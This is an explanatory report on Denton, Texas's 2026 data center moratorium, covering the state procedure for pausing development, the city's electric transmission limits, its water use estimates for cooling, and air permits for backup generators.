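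The two sides also disagree about how much harm the sites do, partly because they consider different kinds of harm. Hudspeth's column dealt with electricity and water, while residents also complained about noise and pollution. Core Scientific now faces a state enforcement case over alleged air quality violations, including excessive emissions and the lack of a required federal permit, according to the KERA News account in Isom's Morning Coffee. The case strengthens the critics' argument for strict rules, although the moratorium does not affect the campus itself.

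If every data center needs a specific-use permit, the council can already turn down a bad application without a moratorium, and Rumohr's view in August looks sound. But a pause would at least keep the council from having to decide too early if it still lacks the standards and studies it needs to judge an application.

Finally, the two sides disagreed about whether to wait for the state. Abbott at first embraced data centers, but in June he called for a ban on building them in rural Texas and told regulators to protect households from the costs of their expansion. He also planned to work with the Legislature to repeal data centers' sales tax exemptions. Opponents of a local moratorium could reasonably expect the state to do more. Stevens preferred to act locally, calling data centers "a Denton issue." The Dallas Focal reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa plans a new statewide moratorium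 in January 2027, which would begin before Denton's 90-day moratorium ended.

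## How Texas law lets a city pause development

A Texas city must follow a procedure in chapter 212 of the Texas *Local Government Code* before it can stop taking development applications. Lawmakers wrote the procedure in 2001, revised it in 2005 and made it much slower in 2025 through House Bill 2559, which took effect that September. A city now needs at least 88 days to adopt a 90-day pause.

### From notice to adoption

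The city must publish the time and place of each hearing in a newspaper at least 30 days beforehand. It must also send the notice by certified mail to anyone who has formally asked the city secretary for it in the previous two years. A developer that expects a moratorium can therefore file a request to ensure it gets a month's warning.

The council then holds two public hearings, the second at least 30 days after the first. Within 12 days of the second hearing, it must give the ordinance a first reading, formally taking up the text at a meeting. The final reading, when the council adopts or rejects the ordinance, comes at least 28 days later. The 88-day minimum is the sum of the notice period, the gap between hearings and the gap between readings, assuming the council gives the first reading on the night of the second hearing.

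| Step | State requirement | Denton |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 30 days before each hearing | Due by 23 August 2026 for the first hearing |
| First hearing | After the notice period | 22 September |
| Second hearing | At least 30 days after the first | Planned for 27 October |
| First reading | Within 12 days of the second hearing | 3 November at the latest |
| Final reading | At least 28 days after the first reading | 1 December |
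| End of the moratorium | 90th day after adoption | 1 March 2027 |
| Extension | No more than 180 days in total | To 30 May 2027 at the latest |
| Next moratorium | Two years after the last one expires | 1 March 2029, or 30 May 2029 after a full extension |

The resolution on the City of Denton's 18 August agenda left five days to publish notice of the first hearing. For a final vote on 1 December to be valid, the first reading had to take place by 3 November, so the second hearing should have fallen between 22 October and 3 November, a range that includes the date staff had planned.

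Denton moved quickly, taking 105 days from the resolution to adoption. A majority of Fort Worth's council members called for a halt in July (Lenzen and Lopez, 2026, *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium*), and the city started the procedure on 11 August, a week before Denton. Fort Worth held its first hearing on 10 November and tentatively planned the second for 12 January 2027, with another council meeting on the matter on 23 February (City of Fort Worth, *Data Centers*). Lubbock's council began the process on the day of Denton's first hearing (Larned, 2026, *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium*). The earliest it could have adopted a moratorium was 19 December.

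One deadline in the statute is unclear. A council that fails to adopt the ordinance "within the period prescribed" may not adopt it at all. That rule dates from when a council had 12 days after the first hearing to decide. House Bill 2559 replaced the 12-day limit with a deadline for starting the decision, but not for finishing it. Denton voted 35 days after the planned date of the second hearing, only a week longer than the minimum wait, so a challenge on this point would probably fail.

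### Six votes out of seven

The ordinance takes effect only if at least three-fourths of all council members vote for it on the final reading. Denton's council has seven members, so the ordinance needed six votes.

The four votes on 4 August were enough to give staff direction, but adopting a moratorium would take six. Before House Bill 2559, four would have been enough for adoption. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of a companion bill by Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, describes the earlier requirement as a simple majority. Bettencourt's bill would have raised it to two-thirds, or five votes in Denton. The three-fourths rule came from House Bill 2559, by Representative Jared Patterson, a Frisco Republican whose district includes part of Denton County.

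The fraction applies to all members, not only those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Only six members voted on 1 December, and the moratorium needed all six votes to pass. It passed 6-0, but any member who had opposed it in August and took part in December could have defeated it alone by voting against it.

### What a city has to prove

The council must also issue written findings that justify the moratorium, "based on reasonably available information." KERA News reported in August that a city may impose a moratorium to prevent a shortage of essential public facilities or to gain time to update its development code. The statute includes both reasons and a third, a "significant need" for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations.

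Denton's concern about its grid does not fit the first of these reasons, a shortage of essential public facilities. The Texas Legislature defines those facilities as "water, sewer, or storm drainage facilities or street improvements," which excludes electricity, so descriptions of the test as covering "power services" are wrong. Denton cannot use DME's transmission lines to show a shortage, however overloaded they are. This is a serious problem for the city because its staff built much of their technical case on those lines.

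Denton could instead cite a shortage of water or wastewater capacity. Its findings would then have to identify which facilities are near, at or beyond capacity, and how much of that capacity is committed to the development in question. They would also have to account for impact fees, the charges developers pay toward new infrastructure. The city might struggle to show that data centers would cause a water shortage, because its code now requires them to use closed-loop cooling.

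A "significant need" for other public facilities looks like more promising grounds for a moratorium if a city owns its electric utility. The statute names police and fire facilities as examples, so the category could include DME's lines, although the text does not mention electricity here either. But the city would have to show that its existing rules could not prevent the overload and that no alternative to a moratorium was satisfactory. It would also need an approved plan and timetable for achieving the moratorium's objectives. DME's proposed improvements would not relieve the lines until almost four years after the longest possible moratorium ends.

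The provision on inadequate rules, which applies only to commercial property, fits Denton best. A city has to show that its existing rules cannot prevent new development from being "detrimental to the public health, safety, or welfare" of residents. The city's findings must identify the harm that would occur without a moratorium, the area and types of property the moratorium covers, and what the city wants its new rules to achieve. The city does not have to show a shortage of essential public facilities.

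Electricity can count under this provision. According to The Dallas Focal, Rosendahl complained that the city had no process to keep DME from overcommitting itself to future connections. The harm would be an overcommitted grid, and the remedy would be a procedure that staff could plausibly write before the moratorium ended. Noise could count too, if the city had evidence that it harmed residents' health or welfare. Residents' complaints about cooling fans may therefore have had more legal weight than under a test limited to public facilities.

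News accounts of the vote suggest different provisions. FOX 4 reported that the aim was to allow time to write regulations, which closely matches the provision on inadequate rules. The KERA News account in Isom's Morning Coffee points to the provision on shortages. The council's written findings would show which one it relied on. Findings based mainly on an electricity shortage are open to challenge. The same evidence about the grid supports a much stronger case if the findings rest on the lack of rules for handling large power requests.

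### Land the statute may not reach

Denton's moratorium extends to utility service areas outside the city limits. A city that cites a shortage of essential public facilities must reasonably limit its moratorium to "areas of the municipality" where the shortage would otherwise occur. A city that instead cites inadequate rules only has to state the moratorium's boundaries, which gives it more room to include areas outside its limits.

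Denton has less power outside the city limits. Chapter 212 generally bars a city from using its subdivision rules to control the business use of land in its extraterritorial jurisdiction, the belt of unincorporated land around it. The city does review the division of land into lots there, and the moratorium's effect there probably depends on that review and on the city's control of utility connections.

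Industrial land is another uncertain case. The statute's procedure covers moratoria on residential and commercial property, but its definition of commercial property excludes land zoned for heavy industry. Data centers often go on industrial land. Neighboring Lewisville, for example, allows them only in industrial districts, with a specific-use permit. If a site counts as heavy industrial, it is unclear from the moratorium provisions whether a city could pause development there without the 88-day procedure or would have to find authority elsewhere in the law. Denton followed the full procedure, but that does not settle whether its moratorium would hold on such land.

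### Extending the moratorium and the two-year bar

To extend the moratorium, the council must publish notice at least 15 days before another hearing. If it waited until 1 March, the last day of the initial period, to hold the hearing, it would have to publish by 14 February. The three-fourths requirement applies to the ordinance that imposes a moratorium, and the extension provisions do not repeat it, so an ordinary majority could probably extend the moratorium. With all seven members present, that would take four votes, the same number as in August.

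The written findings required for an extension may be harder to produce than the votes. The council has to describe the progress it has made, set a definite length for the extension and summarize evidence that the problem "will be resolved within the extended duration of the moratorium." Denton cannot show that its transmission lines will have enough capacity by 30 May 2027, but it could show that it will have finished technical standards and a procedure for reviewing power requests. The city therefore has a strong reason to define the problem from the start as a lack of rules.

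After a moratorium on data centers expires, the statute bars the city from imposing another for two years. The bar applies whether or not the city extended the moratorium, although KERA News described it as a consequence of extending. If Denton lets its moratorium end on 1 March 2027, it cannot impose another on data centers before 1 March 2029.

The bar on a new moratorium could also reach well beyond data centers. It applies if the new moratorium is meant to prevent the same harm as the old one, covers the same kind of property or covers the same area, and any one match is enough. *Did the Legislature Pull Cities Out of their “Comfort Zone”?* (Rubin 2025), a paper written by a land-use lawyer for an audience of Texas city attorneys, summarizes the rule in the same way. If the rule is read literally, Denton's citywide pause on data centers would prevent the city from pausing apartment construction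 in 2028, even if its sewers were full. A court might read the provision more narrowly, but Denton has accepted the risk of a literal reading for a halt of at most 180 days.

### Projects that came first

State law protects developers who file before a moratorium begins. Chapter 245 of the same code generally requires a city to judge a project under the rules in force when the developer filed the first permit application. This protection usually carries over to later permits for the same project, so a city usually cannot approve a developer's plans for a site and then apply stricter rules to the building permit.

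The moratorium provisions preserve these rights. A city may not stop a developer from filing further applications for a project already in progress under chapter 245, or refuse to process them. It also may not delay a zoning application filed before the moratorium took effect. The law therefore largely required Denton to exempt Core Scientific and QumulusAI, and the council could not have used this moratorium to halt their two approved projects.

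Core Scientific would have to rely on Chapter 245 to claim that equipment serving its existing campus is exempt. Its claim for a separate data center on a new site would be weaker, unless it had filed an application before 1 December. Looking for land, as McPhate reported the company was doing in September, does not create a right under Chapter 245.

An applicant who files too late can still ask for a waiver if it claims a right under a development agreement or provides the public facilities at issue at its own cost. The council must vote on the request within 10 days, but the statute does not require it to grant the waiver. A wealthy data center company might well offer to pay for electrical equipment, though money alone would not quickly solve DME's transmission problem.

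### The incentive to file early

Because early applications are protected, a long notice period gives developers a reason to apply quickly. The final text of House Bill 2559, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium*, shows the removed provisions that had limited this problem. A city used to publish notice four days before a hearing, and a temporary moratorium began on the fifth business day after publication. The city could then stop accepting applications while it held hearings and decided whether to adopt a longer moratorium.

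If Denton had published notice on 18 August under those rules, it could have stopped taking applications on 25 August. Under the new law, it had to keep accepting them for another 98 days. Developers who followed the news had more time, since the council had publicly told staff on 4 August to proceed.

There is little sign that a rush followed in Denton. DME's queue was empty in August, and the only exempt projects named in the December reports are the two approved ones. An application could still have arrived in the autumn. A developer starting from nothing would have struggled to secure land and prepare plans in 15 weeks, but one that already controlled a site could have filed much sooner.

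Denton also has some protection that many Texas cities lack, because it owns its electric utility, DME. A developer that files during the notice period can have its building application judged under the older rules, but that does not guarantee it the power contract a data center needs. A city served by a private electric company would have less control over such a developer.

### The case for a slower procedure, and the cities' reply

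Patterson and Bettencourt presented their bills as a matter of fairness to property owners. According to the House committee's account in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, Patterson argued that different rules for residential and commercial property denied developers "equitable due process and transparency." Bettencourt called the difference a "loophole." A city could extend a residential moratorium with no limit on its total length, while the law already capped some commercial moratoria at 180 days and required detailed findings to extend them.

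Housing was a large part of the argument for the bill. In a statement published by the Senate Research Center, Bettencourt said it would prevent indefinite delays to residential projects and help address housing shortages. Rubin places House Bill 2559 among several 2025 bills that limited cities' control over land use. He cites a state comptroller's report that median home prices in Texas rose 40 percent between 2019 and 2023, and a study quoted in that report that estimated the state was short 306,000 homes. The House passed the bill 127-17 and the Senate passed it 26-5.

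Little of that argument applies to data centers, which do not house anyone. They also faced less risk of an indefinite halt, because a city that paused commercial development over inadequate rules was already subject to the 90-day and 180-day limits. For such a moratorium, the changes mainly lengthened the notice period, raised the voting threshold and ended the temporary halt.

The fairness argument still has some merit. A company may spend heavily on land and engineering before it files anything, and under the old law it could learn of a moratorium only about a week before the city stopped taking applications. Texas Policy Research, a policy group that analyzed the bill, made a similar point about "minimal notice and limited due process." A supermajority requirement also protects developers from a narrow council majority that wants to respond to public anger without much evidence.

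Cities respond that the procedure now makes it hard to act in time. The Texas Municipal League, which represents city governments, said lawmakers had changed the law "to make moratoria harder to adopt and sustain," according to KERA News. The league warned cities to prepare for a "months-long process" before they could use a shortage to justify pausing development. By August, the slow procedure had become an argument against a moratorium in Denton.

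The League's strongest objection is to the loss of the temporary halt. The city could have briefly stopped taking applications while still giving landowners more chance to object through longer notice and a second hearing. Lawmakers could have kept the temporary halt and ended it automatically unless three-fourths of the council voted to continue. Developers would still have had reason to complain, because a project can lose its financing after even a few months' delay. But the city would not have had to announce a pause and then keep accepting applications for three months.

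## Whether Denton has the electricity

Denton can buy more electricity than it can safely bring into the city on a hot afternoon. Power plants all over Texas feed ERCOT's grid, and DME also has long-term contracts and the city's own gas plant. In 2024, Birdseye told KERA News that the utility would arrange Core Scientific's supply itself. But power from a distant wind farm can reach Denton only if the transmission lines and substations have spare capacity, and city staff say little is left. The renewable energy credits that the data centers buy do not add capacity, because a credit only certifies that someone generated a megawatt-hour from a renewable source.

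### What "at capacity" means

Lines at 345 kilovolts (kV) carry power over long distances. Large transformers then lower the voltage to 138 kV, and smaller lines carry the power to substations around the city. Heat limits how much power each piece of equipment can carry, because an overloaded line stretches and sags toward the ground, and an overloaded transformer's insulation breaks down.

Planners leave a margin below those limits because equipment fails. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts at once to neighboring lines. The grid must therefore be able to lose any single line, transformer or generator at the summer peak without overloading the rest. A system "at capacity" in this sense can work normally every day, but it could not take on much more demand and still meet that requirement.

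*Denton Area Transmission Improvements* (Zimmerer, 2026), a DME presentation to ERCOT's planning group, lists overloads on several 138-kV lines and on the transformers that step power down from 345 kV. A regional plan had flagged the transformers in 2020, the year before Core Scientific came to Denton, which supports the staff finding that the system was near its limits before the new developments connected. DME responded by raising the transformers' official rating after an engineering study, so it has already used one of the cheaper remedies.

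In January 2025, a utility executive wrote in an email that the AI campus was "utilizing the majority of extra system capacity" and that more large users would worsen the overloads. Bloomberg saw the email and described it that July in a story reproduced in the blog post *Core Scientific -- CoreWeave -- Denton, TX* (2025). The email came more than a year before Stevens raised the idea of a moratorium, so DME did not invent the capacity problem to justify one.

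### How large 75 megawatts is

The table compares Denton's other demand with 75 MW, the likely limit Puente gave for a new project. The figures for peak demand and annual growth are Zimmerer's.

| Demand | Megawatts | Compared with the 2024 peak |
|---|---|---|
| DME's summer peak in 2024 | 409 | 100% |
| Core Scientific, contracted | 391 | 96% |
| QumulusAI, contracted | 20 | 5% |
| New demand that is likely too large, according to Puente | Above 75 | Above 18% |
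| One year of ordinary growth | About 11 | 2.65% |

Zimmerer lists the data centers separately from DME's other customers, so the 409 MW appears to exclude them. If so, the two sites could draw as much power as everyone else in Denton combined at the summer peak.

New homes and shops also need capacity on the lines. If demand from other customers grows by 2.65 percent a year, it will rise by about 60 MW between 2026 and 2031, the earliest date staff give for relief. That growth could use most of a 75 MW margin without any new data center.

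Still, 75 MW may not be a precise measure of spare capacity. Hudspeth noted in his column that ERCOT must evaluate new projects above that size, so Puente may have meant that Denton could not support a project large enough to need that review. The limit would also depend on the site, because one substation may have more spare capacity than another.

No new applicant was waiting for power in August, but an existing customer may have been. Zimmerer reported 297 MW of data center demand online in April and another 114 MW with signed connection agreements. The sum, 411 MW, matches the combined total of the two contracts, which implies that DME had yet to connect 94 MW of Core Scientific's allowance.

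DME had made power for the last phase of the campus conditional on fixing the overloads. With cooling added, the 262 MW of computers that Epoch AI counted in July 2026 could use most or all of the 297 MW. Building A, due to open in May 2027, may therefore need some of the remaining 94 MW years before the main transmission work is finished. DME has planned smaller improvements, including an upgrade of the line between the Denton West and RD Wells substations, due in July 2025. If those do not free enough capacity, Denton has promised power it cannot yet deliver. Rosendahl wants a new procedure to prevent that kind of mistake.

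### ERCOT's review of the transmission plan

In February 2026, DME sent ERCOT its plan to build about 12 miles of new 345-kV line, about eight miles of new 138-kV lines, a switching station and two interchanges where power can pass between the two voltages. DME estimated the cost at $222.4 million and expected to finish by summer 2030. According to The Dallas Focal, the September staff report gave a cost of $300 million and a completion date of 2031 at the earliest. The higher figure may include other work, since the staff report referred to several projects, or the estimates may have risen.

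ERCOT then began its own review. In April, Richardson (2026) explained in *Denton Municipal Electric (DME)* that ERCOT would simulate equipment failures and check whether the remaining lines and transformers stayed within their emergency ratings. In August, in a second presentation with the same title, Richardson (2026) reported preliminary results showing five overloads in a simulation of the 2031 summer peak, each following the loss of a single piece of equipment. ERCOT concluded that the area needed transmission improvements.

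This is the strongest evidence for the city's position, since ERCOT has no stake in whether Denton pauses data centers. But it concerns 2031, after five more years of growth, and does not show that Denton's lines are overloaded today or that they could not handle one more 20 MW site. Still, it means the city cannot count on having room for a second large campus before the improvements are complete.

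ERCOT disagreed with DME about how to fix the overloads. DME had compared seven options and found that only its own plan resolved every overload. In ERCOT's simulation, that plan left two overloads, while upgrading about 23 miles of existing lines left none. Different assumptions may explain the conflict. ERCOT's model included 362 MW of expected additional demand in Denton County, and ERCOT changed its study year from 2030 to 2031 between April and August.

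The option ERCOT favored would also let the study area serve about 1,058 MW of additional demand. That is 14 times Puente's figure and more than twice the demand of the two data centers. Denton would have to share this capacity with other utilities' customers, because the study covers the whole county. Even so, the shortage of transmission capacity looks temporary.

Upgrading existing lines could be quicker than DME's plan because it needs little new land, although crews may have to take lines out of service during the work. As of August, ERCOT had not published a cost or completion date for this option. Its staff planned to ask the board in December 2026 to endorse a project. The $300 million figure and the 2031 date both come from DME's side, so either could change if the board endorses the line upgrades instead.

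The best practical reason to control new connections in the meantime is that data centers can be built faster than the transmission lines they need. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, companies can build very large data centers in 18 to 24 months, while high-voltage transmission upgrades often take 7 to 10 years. In Denton, Core Scientific had seven AI buildings running about 20 months after the conversion began. In 2024, DME expected to finish its transmission improvements between 2027 and 2029, but it now expects to finish them in 2031 at the earliest. A data center approved in 2027 could therefore be ready two years before those improvements are.

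DME may not be able to refuse such a customer. In 2024, Birdseye told KERA News that DME had to serve Core Scientific just as it must serve "any homeowner, commercial or industrial customer" in its area. If the same duty covers a new data center, DME could protect itself mainly by setting the conditions and date of connection, and it would need a clear procedure to do that consistently.

### From a flexible load to a firm one

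The 2024 switch from mining to AI raised the peak demand that DME must plan for by hundreds of megawatts, far more than it raised the contracted amount. Wholesale prices often rise on the hot afternoons when the lines are busiest, so the mine's demand could fall close to zero at those times. The AI campus is a firm load and could draw up to 391 MW during the same hours.

Puente acknowledged to Bloomberg that the site would now need power around the clock, but he expected backup generators and batteries to ease the strain. They could help if Core Scientific used them when the lines were close to their limits, not only during outages.

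Brian Beck, then a council member, saw an advantage in the change. In a Facebook post quoted by KERA News, he wrote that a firm load would let the city contract directly for wind and solar power to cover it, and that a contract for a firm load was more reliable than one for a variable load. That is a good argument about buying electricity, but a firm load needs as much capacity on the power lines as a variable load of the same size.

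DME's long-term forecasts rose during 2024. In August, it expected peak demand to grow by more than 56 percent by 2044, or by 84 percent with a strong economy and more switching from other fuels to electricity. In November, after Core Scientific decided to convert the whole site, DME forecast a 73 percent increase in peak demand and a 167 percent increase in annual electricity use, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million megawatt-hours. Total use grows faster than the peak because an AI campus keeps running on mild nights, when households need little power.

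The 73 percent forecast now looks low. A 73 percent increase from the 2024 peak of 409 MW would bring demand to about 710 MW in 2044, but that peak plus Core Scientific's allowance is already 800 MW. DME may have started from a figure that included some of the mine's demand, or expected the campus to draw less than its contract allows.

Zimmerer's 2026 presentation allows a rough update, though it has no forecast for 2044. If ordinary demand keeps growing by 2.65 percent a year and both data centers draw their full allowance, the peak in 2044 would be about 1,100 MW, or 2.7 times the 2024 level. Growth is unlikely to stay that steady for 20 years. Even if other customers' demand did not grow, the two contracts would double the 2024 peak.

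### Who would lose power in an emergency

Denton could also lose power because of a shortage elsewhere in Texas. When power plants across the state cannot meet demand, ERCOT orders load shedding and each utility has to cut its share. Puente told the council in November 2024 that the AI campus would raise Denton's share from 0.5 percent to 1 percent.

Those percentages are about right. Denton's 409 MW was just under 0.5 percent of the statewide record at the time. With Core Scientific's full allowance added, the total would be about 0.9 percent of the new record of 91,308 MW, which ERCOT set on 22 July 2026, according to the Texas Tribune.

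Birdseye called 1 percent "still a small percentage" and used a statewide cut of 5 MW as his example. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of about 20,000 MW at the worst point. At 1 percent, Denton would have to shed 200 MW in a cut of that size, instead of 100 MW.

The effect on residents would depend on whether DME also cut power to the campus. The table is based on Core Scientific drawing 391 MW and everyone else drawing 409 MW. Demand in a winter storm would differ, but the comparison would be similar.

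| Situation | Total cut in Denton | Cut to customers other than Core Scientific | Share of those customers' demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI campus | 100 MW | 100 MW | 24% |
| DME cuts everyone in proportion | 200 MW | About 102 MW | 25% |
| DME cuts the campus first | 200 MW | 0 MW | 0% |
| DME spares the campus | 200 MW | 200 MW | 49% |

A doubled share of the cut therefore doesn't harm residents if the campus takes its part, and cutting the campus's power first could even protect them. If DME spared the campus, other customers would lose twice as much power as before. Ordinary neighborhoods would lose even more, because DME tries to keep hospitals and emergency services running.

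Puente said that DME would treat Core Scientific like its other firm customers, so the campus has no stated exemption from power cuts. The campus has backup generators, and the two substations planned for the site should make it easier to disconnect without affecting homes. But KERA News's account of the 2024 discussion includes no commitment to cut the campus's power first. The city could seek that commitment in future power contracts, which would do more for residents in a winter storm than a 90-day pause.

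State law may settle part of the question. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, includes requirements for large customers to reduce their demand, according to the *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the ERCOT grid. Denton would still need to know whether those requirements apply to a campus that was already connected.

### Whether households are protected from higher bills

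City officials have presented the data centers as a good deal for other electricity customers. In February 2024, Naulty described a proposed second data center as "virtually a riskless deal" and said it had the same structure as Core Scientific's, according to KERA News (2024).

The companies must pay their own power and transmission costs, as Birdseye told Bailey, so households do not pay for the electricity that the data centers use. Households do help pay for the wider transmission network, because utilities in the ERCOT region share the cost of transmission projects according to their demand at the summer peaks. Since the cost is shared, residents who fear paying for the whole project are probably mistaken. If Denton's share were 1 percent, its customers would owe about $2.2 million of DME's $222.4 million plan, before financing costs.

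The same method could also raise Denton's share of the cost of transmission projects across the ERCOT grid. A mine that shuts down at the summer peaks adds little to that share, but an AI campus that keeps running could nearly double it. Households are protected only if Core Scientific pays the whole increase, as Birdseye's description of the contract suggests it must. The way utilities share transmission costs may change, because Texas RE lists a review of it among the work under Senate Bill 6.

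An analysis seen by Bloomberg estimated that the expansion would generate more than $600 million in property and sales tax, more than double what the city planned to spend. The planned spending could therefore be up to about $300 million. Bloomberg reported that the city would pass any extra costs on to the operator, but did not itemize the spending or say how much of it the operator would repay.

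No contract with DME can protect residents from higher wholesale prices if data centers across Texas increase demand faster than companies build power plants. Denton adds little to that demand, since Core Scientific's full allowance is about 0.4 percent of the statewide demand record. Turning away another data center would have little effect on wholesale prices if the company built elsewhere on the ERCOT grid.

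Any savings from QumulusAI, the smaller project, would also be modest. DME expects $2.5 million in net income from it over five years, according to Community Impact, or about $7 a year for each of DME's 71,815 meters. Core Scientific buys far more electricity and could contribute more, but Birdseye said only that its AI operation had "the potential to reduce rate pressure" on residents, which could mean smaller increases instead of lower bills.

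Naulty's claim that the deals have "only upside, no downside" goes too far. If large customers help pay DME's fixed costs, much of that money would come from one company, Core Scientific. If the campus closed, the collateral DME holds would cover unpaid bills, but the utility would still have to maintain its network and recover the lost contribution from its other customers. The more DME relies on Core Scientific to hold down household rates, the more those rates could rise if the company left.

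## Water use and air pollution

How much water Core Scientific's campus needs depends largely on how the company cools its computers. City staff estimate that the campus needs little. Air pollution is the more serious complaint, because the state has an enforcement case pending against the site.

### How cooling uses up water

A data center removes heat in two stages. Air or a liquid carries the heat away from the computers, and other equipment then releases it outdoors. Hill Country Alliance's *Data Centers and Water Use* (2025), a guide for Texas communities, describes air as unsuitable for the first stage at large facilities. Most modern data centers use a liquid instead, often pumping it through cold plates against the chips. The liquid recirculates through sealed pipes, so the industry calls the system a closed loop.

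Most water loss happens in the second stage. In a dry system, fans blow outdoor air across pipes of hot liquid, as in a car radiator, and no water escapes. An evaporative system lets some water evaporate, which absorbs a lot of heat. In direct evaporative cooling, fans pull outside air through wet pads and send the cooler, damper air into the computer rooms. In indirect evaporative cooling, the water evaporates in separate equipment, often a cooling tower, and the damp air never reaches the computers.

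Evaporative cooling uses up water because the vapor drifts away. Each gallon that evaporates carries off about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing one megawatt of heat for a year takes about 3.4 million gallons. Actual use is higher because minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain some of it and add fresh water. UT Dallas (2026) gives an upper figure of 25.5 million liters, or 6.7 million gallons, a year for each megawatt.

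A closed-loop system can still evaporate water, because the sealed pipes indoors can pass their heat to a cooling tower outdoors. Core Scientific planned to avoid this in its first two AI buildings by using 60 air-cooled heat exchangers, according to KERA News. Whether Denton's new closed-loop requirement keeps cooling towers out of future sites depends on how the code defines "closed-loop." A commission advising the City of Fort Worth was more explicit, recommending "non-evaporative, closed-loop technology."

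### The city's water estimates

In August, staff gave the council water use figures for three kinds of cooling, according to KERA News. The table converts these figures into the number of households that would use the same amount, at about 130,000 gallons a year each. That rate follows from figures in The Texas Tribune (2025), which reports that 25 billion gallons is 0.4 percent of the state's annual water use and that 2.7 percent is as much as 1.3 million average American households use. The last column gives the size of an evaporatively cooled site that would use the same amount of water at UT Dallas's upper rate.

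| Cooling method | Staff figure, in gallons | Households using as much in a year | Size of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, first fill | 3 million to 5 million | 23 to 38 | — |
| Closed loop, each year | 60,000 to 100,000 | Less than 1 | — |
| Direct evaporative | 3.6 million to 1.6 billion | 28 to 12,300 | 0.5 to 240 MW |
| Indirect evaporative | 151.9 million to 4.9 billion | 1,200 to 37,700 | 23 to 730 MW |

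KERA News gives no period or facility size for the evaporative ranges. They are probably annual, since staff compared them with the annual figure for a closed loop. The top of the direct range is more than 400 times the bottom, so the range must cover sites of very different sizes. The ranges therefore don't show how much water any one data center would save by changing its cooling system, or that indirect systems use more than direct ones at the same site.

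A fairer comparison of the cooling methods holds size fixed. Core Scientific had about 262 MW of computers running in July 2026. Cooling them by evaporation all year would take 0.9 billion to 1.8 billion gallons of water, as much as 7,000 to 14,000 households use. The staff estimates that the company's closed loop loses less water than one household uses.

Community Impact, citing city staff, gives a lower estimate of 1.5 million to 3 million gallons for Core Scientific's first fill, plus a one-time flush that may explain the difference. In both estimates, the annual loss is about 2 percent of the fill. The campus's office building is expected to use far more than that loss, roughly 2.4 million gallons a year. Together, the offices and the cooling system would use about as much water as 19 households. Hudspeth's column in The Cross Timbers Gazette (2026) put the initial fill and testing at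 both data centers at less than one percent of the water Denton treats in a year.

These figures are estimates, but even if the cooling system lost ten times as much water as staff expect, it would still use less than the offices. Staff are also more cautious in their estimate than some companies are in their claims. Oracle (2026) says that the closed loops in its own AI data centers rarely need refilling and that their ongoing water use for cooling is "effectively zero." Denton could settle the matter by publishing the campus's metered water use.

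Staff described QumulusAI's cooling system as air-cooled, needing water only when the air is too dry, while the company's Spencer Smith described a closed loop that uses none. Both could be describing sealed pipes that release heat to the air. The city had no separate water estimate for the project, but neither description suggests heavy use.

A closed loop also produces little wastewater, though its coolant often contains chemicals. Community Impact reports that a third party removes Core Scientific's discharge water and treats it elsewhere. Puente said wastewater from the two sites would go through the city's treatment plant, but he may have meant only sewage from offices and restrooms.

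If the estimates are roughly right, Denton cannot use the two existing sites as evidence that data centers are causing a water shortage. It would have to base that argument on future sites with a different design.

### The cost in electricity

According to ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water*, data centers can be cooled without water but often use it to reduce electricity use. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which a dry system cannot do. So on a 100-degree afternoon, a dry system's fans have to work harder, and the site may also need chillers, which work like large refrigerators.

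DME's lines have the least spare capacity on those same afternoons. Denton's closed-loop requirement therefore protects the water supply but puts some added strain on the grid if developers meet it with dry cooling. The strain should be smaller for liquid-cooled AI chips, which can run on fairly warm coolant, than for air-cooled rooms.

Generating the extra electricity can also use water, because many power plants evaporate water for cooling. UT Dallas counts this as a data center's indirect water consumption. Most of it would occur elsewhere in Texas, so it matters more to the state than to Denton's water utility.

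A local supplier can influence a developer's choice of cooling system. KERA News' *Data centers require substantial water, energy. Sustainable practices, technology can lessen impact* (2026) describes a data center that Microsoft plans in Medina County, near San Antonio. After a water supplier asked Microsoft to reconsider its needs, the company agreed to give up evaporative cooling and cut its planned water use by 85 percent, or 150,000 gallons a day. Denton is in a better position than that supplier because it sells both water and electricity and can weigh one against the other.

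### Why the campus has generators

DME cannot promise the campus uninterrupted power, and Birdseye told KERA News in 2024 that possible outages were one reason for its backup generators. Data centers commonly use diesel generators because they start within seconds and burn fuel stored on site, so they can keep running if a winter storm disrupts gas supplies.

Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone in sunlight. The generators emit these pollutants even in years without an outage, because operators run them for testing and maintenance. In *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* (Simon, 2026), which KEYT also published, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor air permits for on-site power since 2024. The permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators and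 allow them to emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides.

Running the generators on hot, sunny afternoons to reduce the load on DME's lines would add nitrogen oxides to the air when ozone forms most readily. Batteries could provide the same reduction without the exhaust.

### Minor and major air permits

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues and enforces air permits. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026), a presentation for residents, lists diesel generators and gas turbines as the main data center equipment that needs these permits. A New Source Review permit allows a company to build equipment and release pollution from it. A federal operating permit, or Title V permit, is for major sources of pollution and gathers the rules that apply to a site into one document. TCEQ says the operating permit is meant to improve compliance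 and does not itself authorize construction or emissions.

A standard permit is a simpler form of New Source Review. TCEQ writes the conditions in advance for a type of equipment, and a developer registers and agrees to follow them. Texas rules don't allow a standard permit for a new major source, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*.

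Whether a source is major depends on its potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release under its binding limits. The usual threshold for an operating permit is 100 tons a year of a pollutant. In Denton County it is 25 tons for nitrogen oxides, because the Dallas-Fort Worth area has a severe ozone problem under federal standards. A developer can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions. According to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal guide, a site that exceeds its cap may become a major source retroactively.

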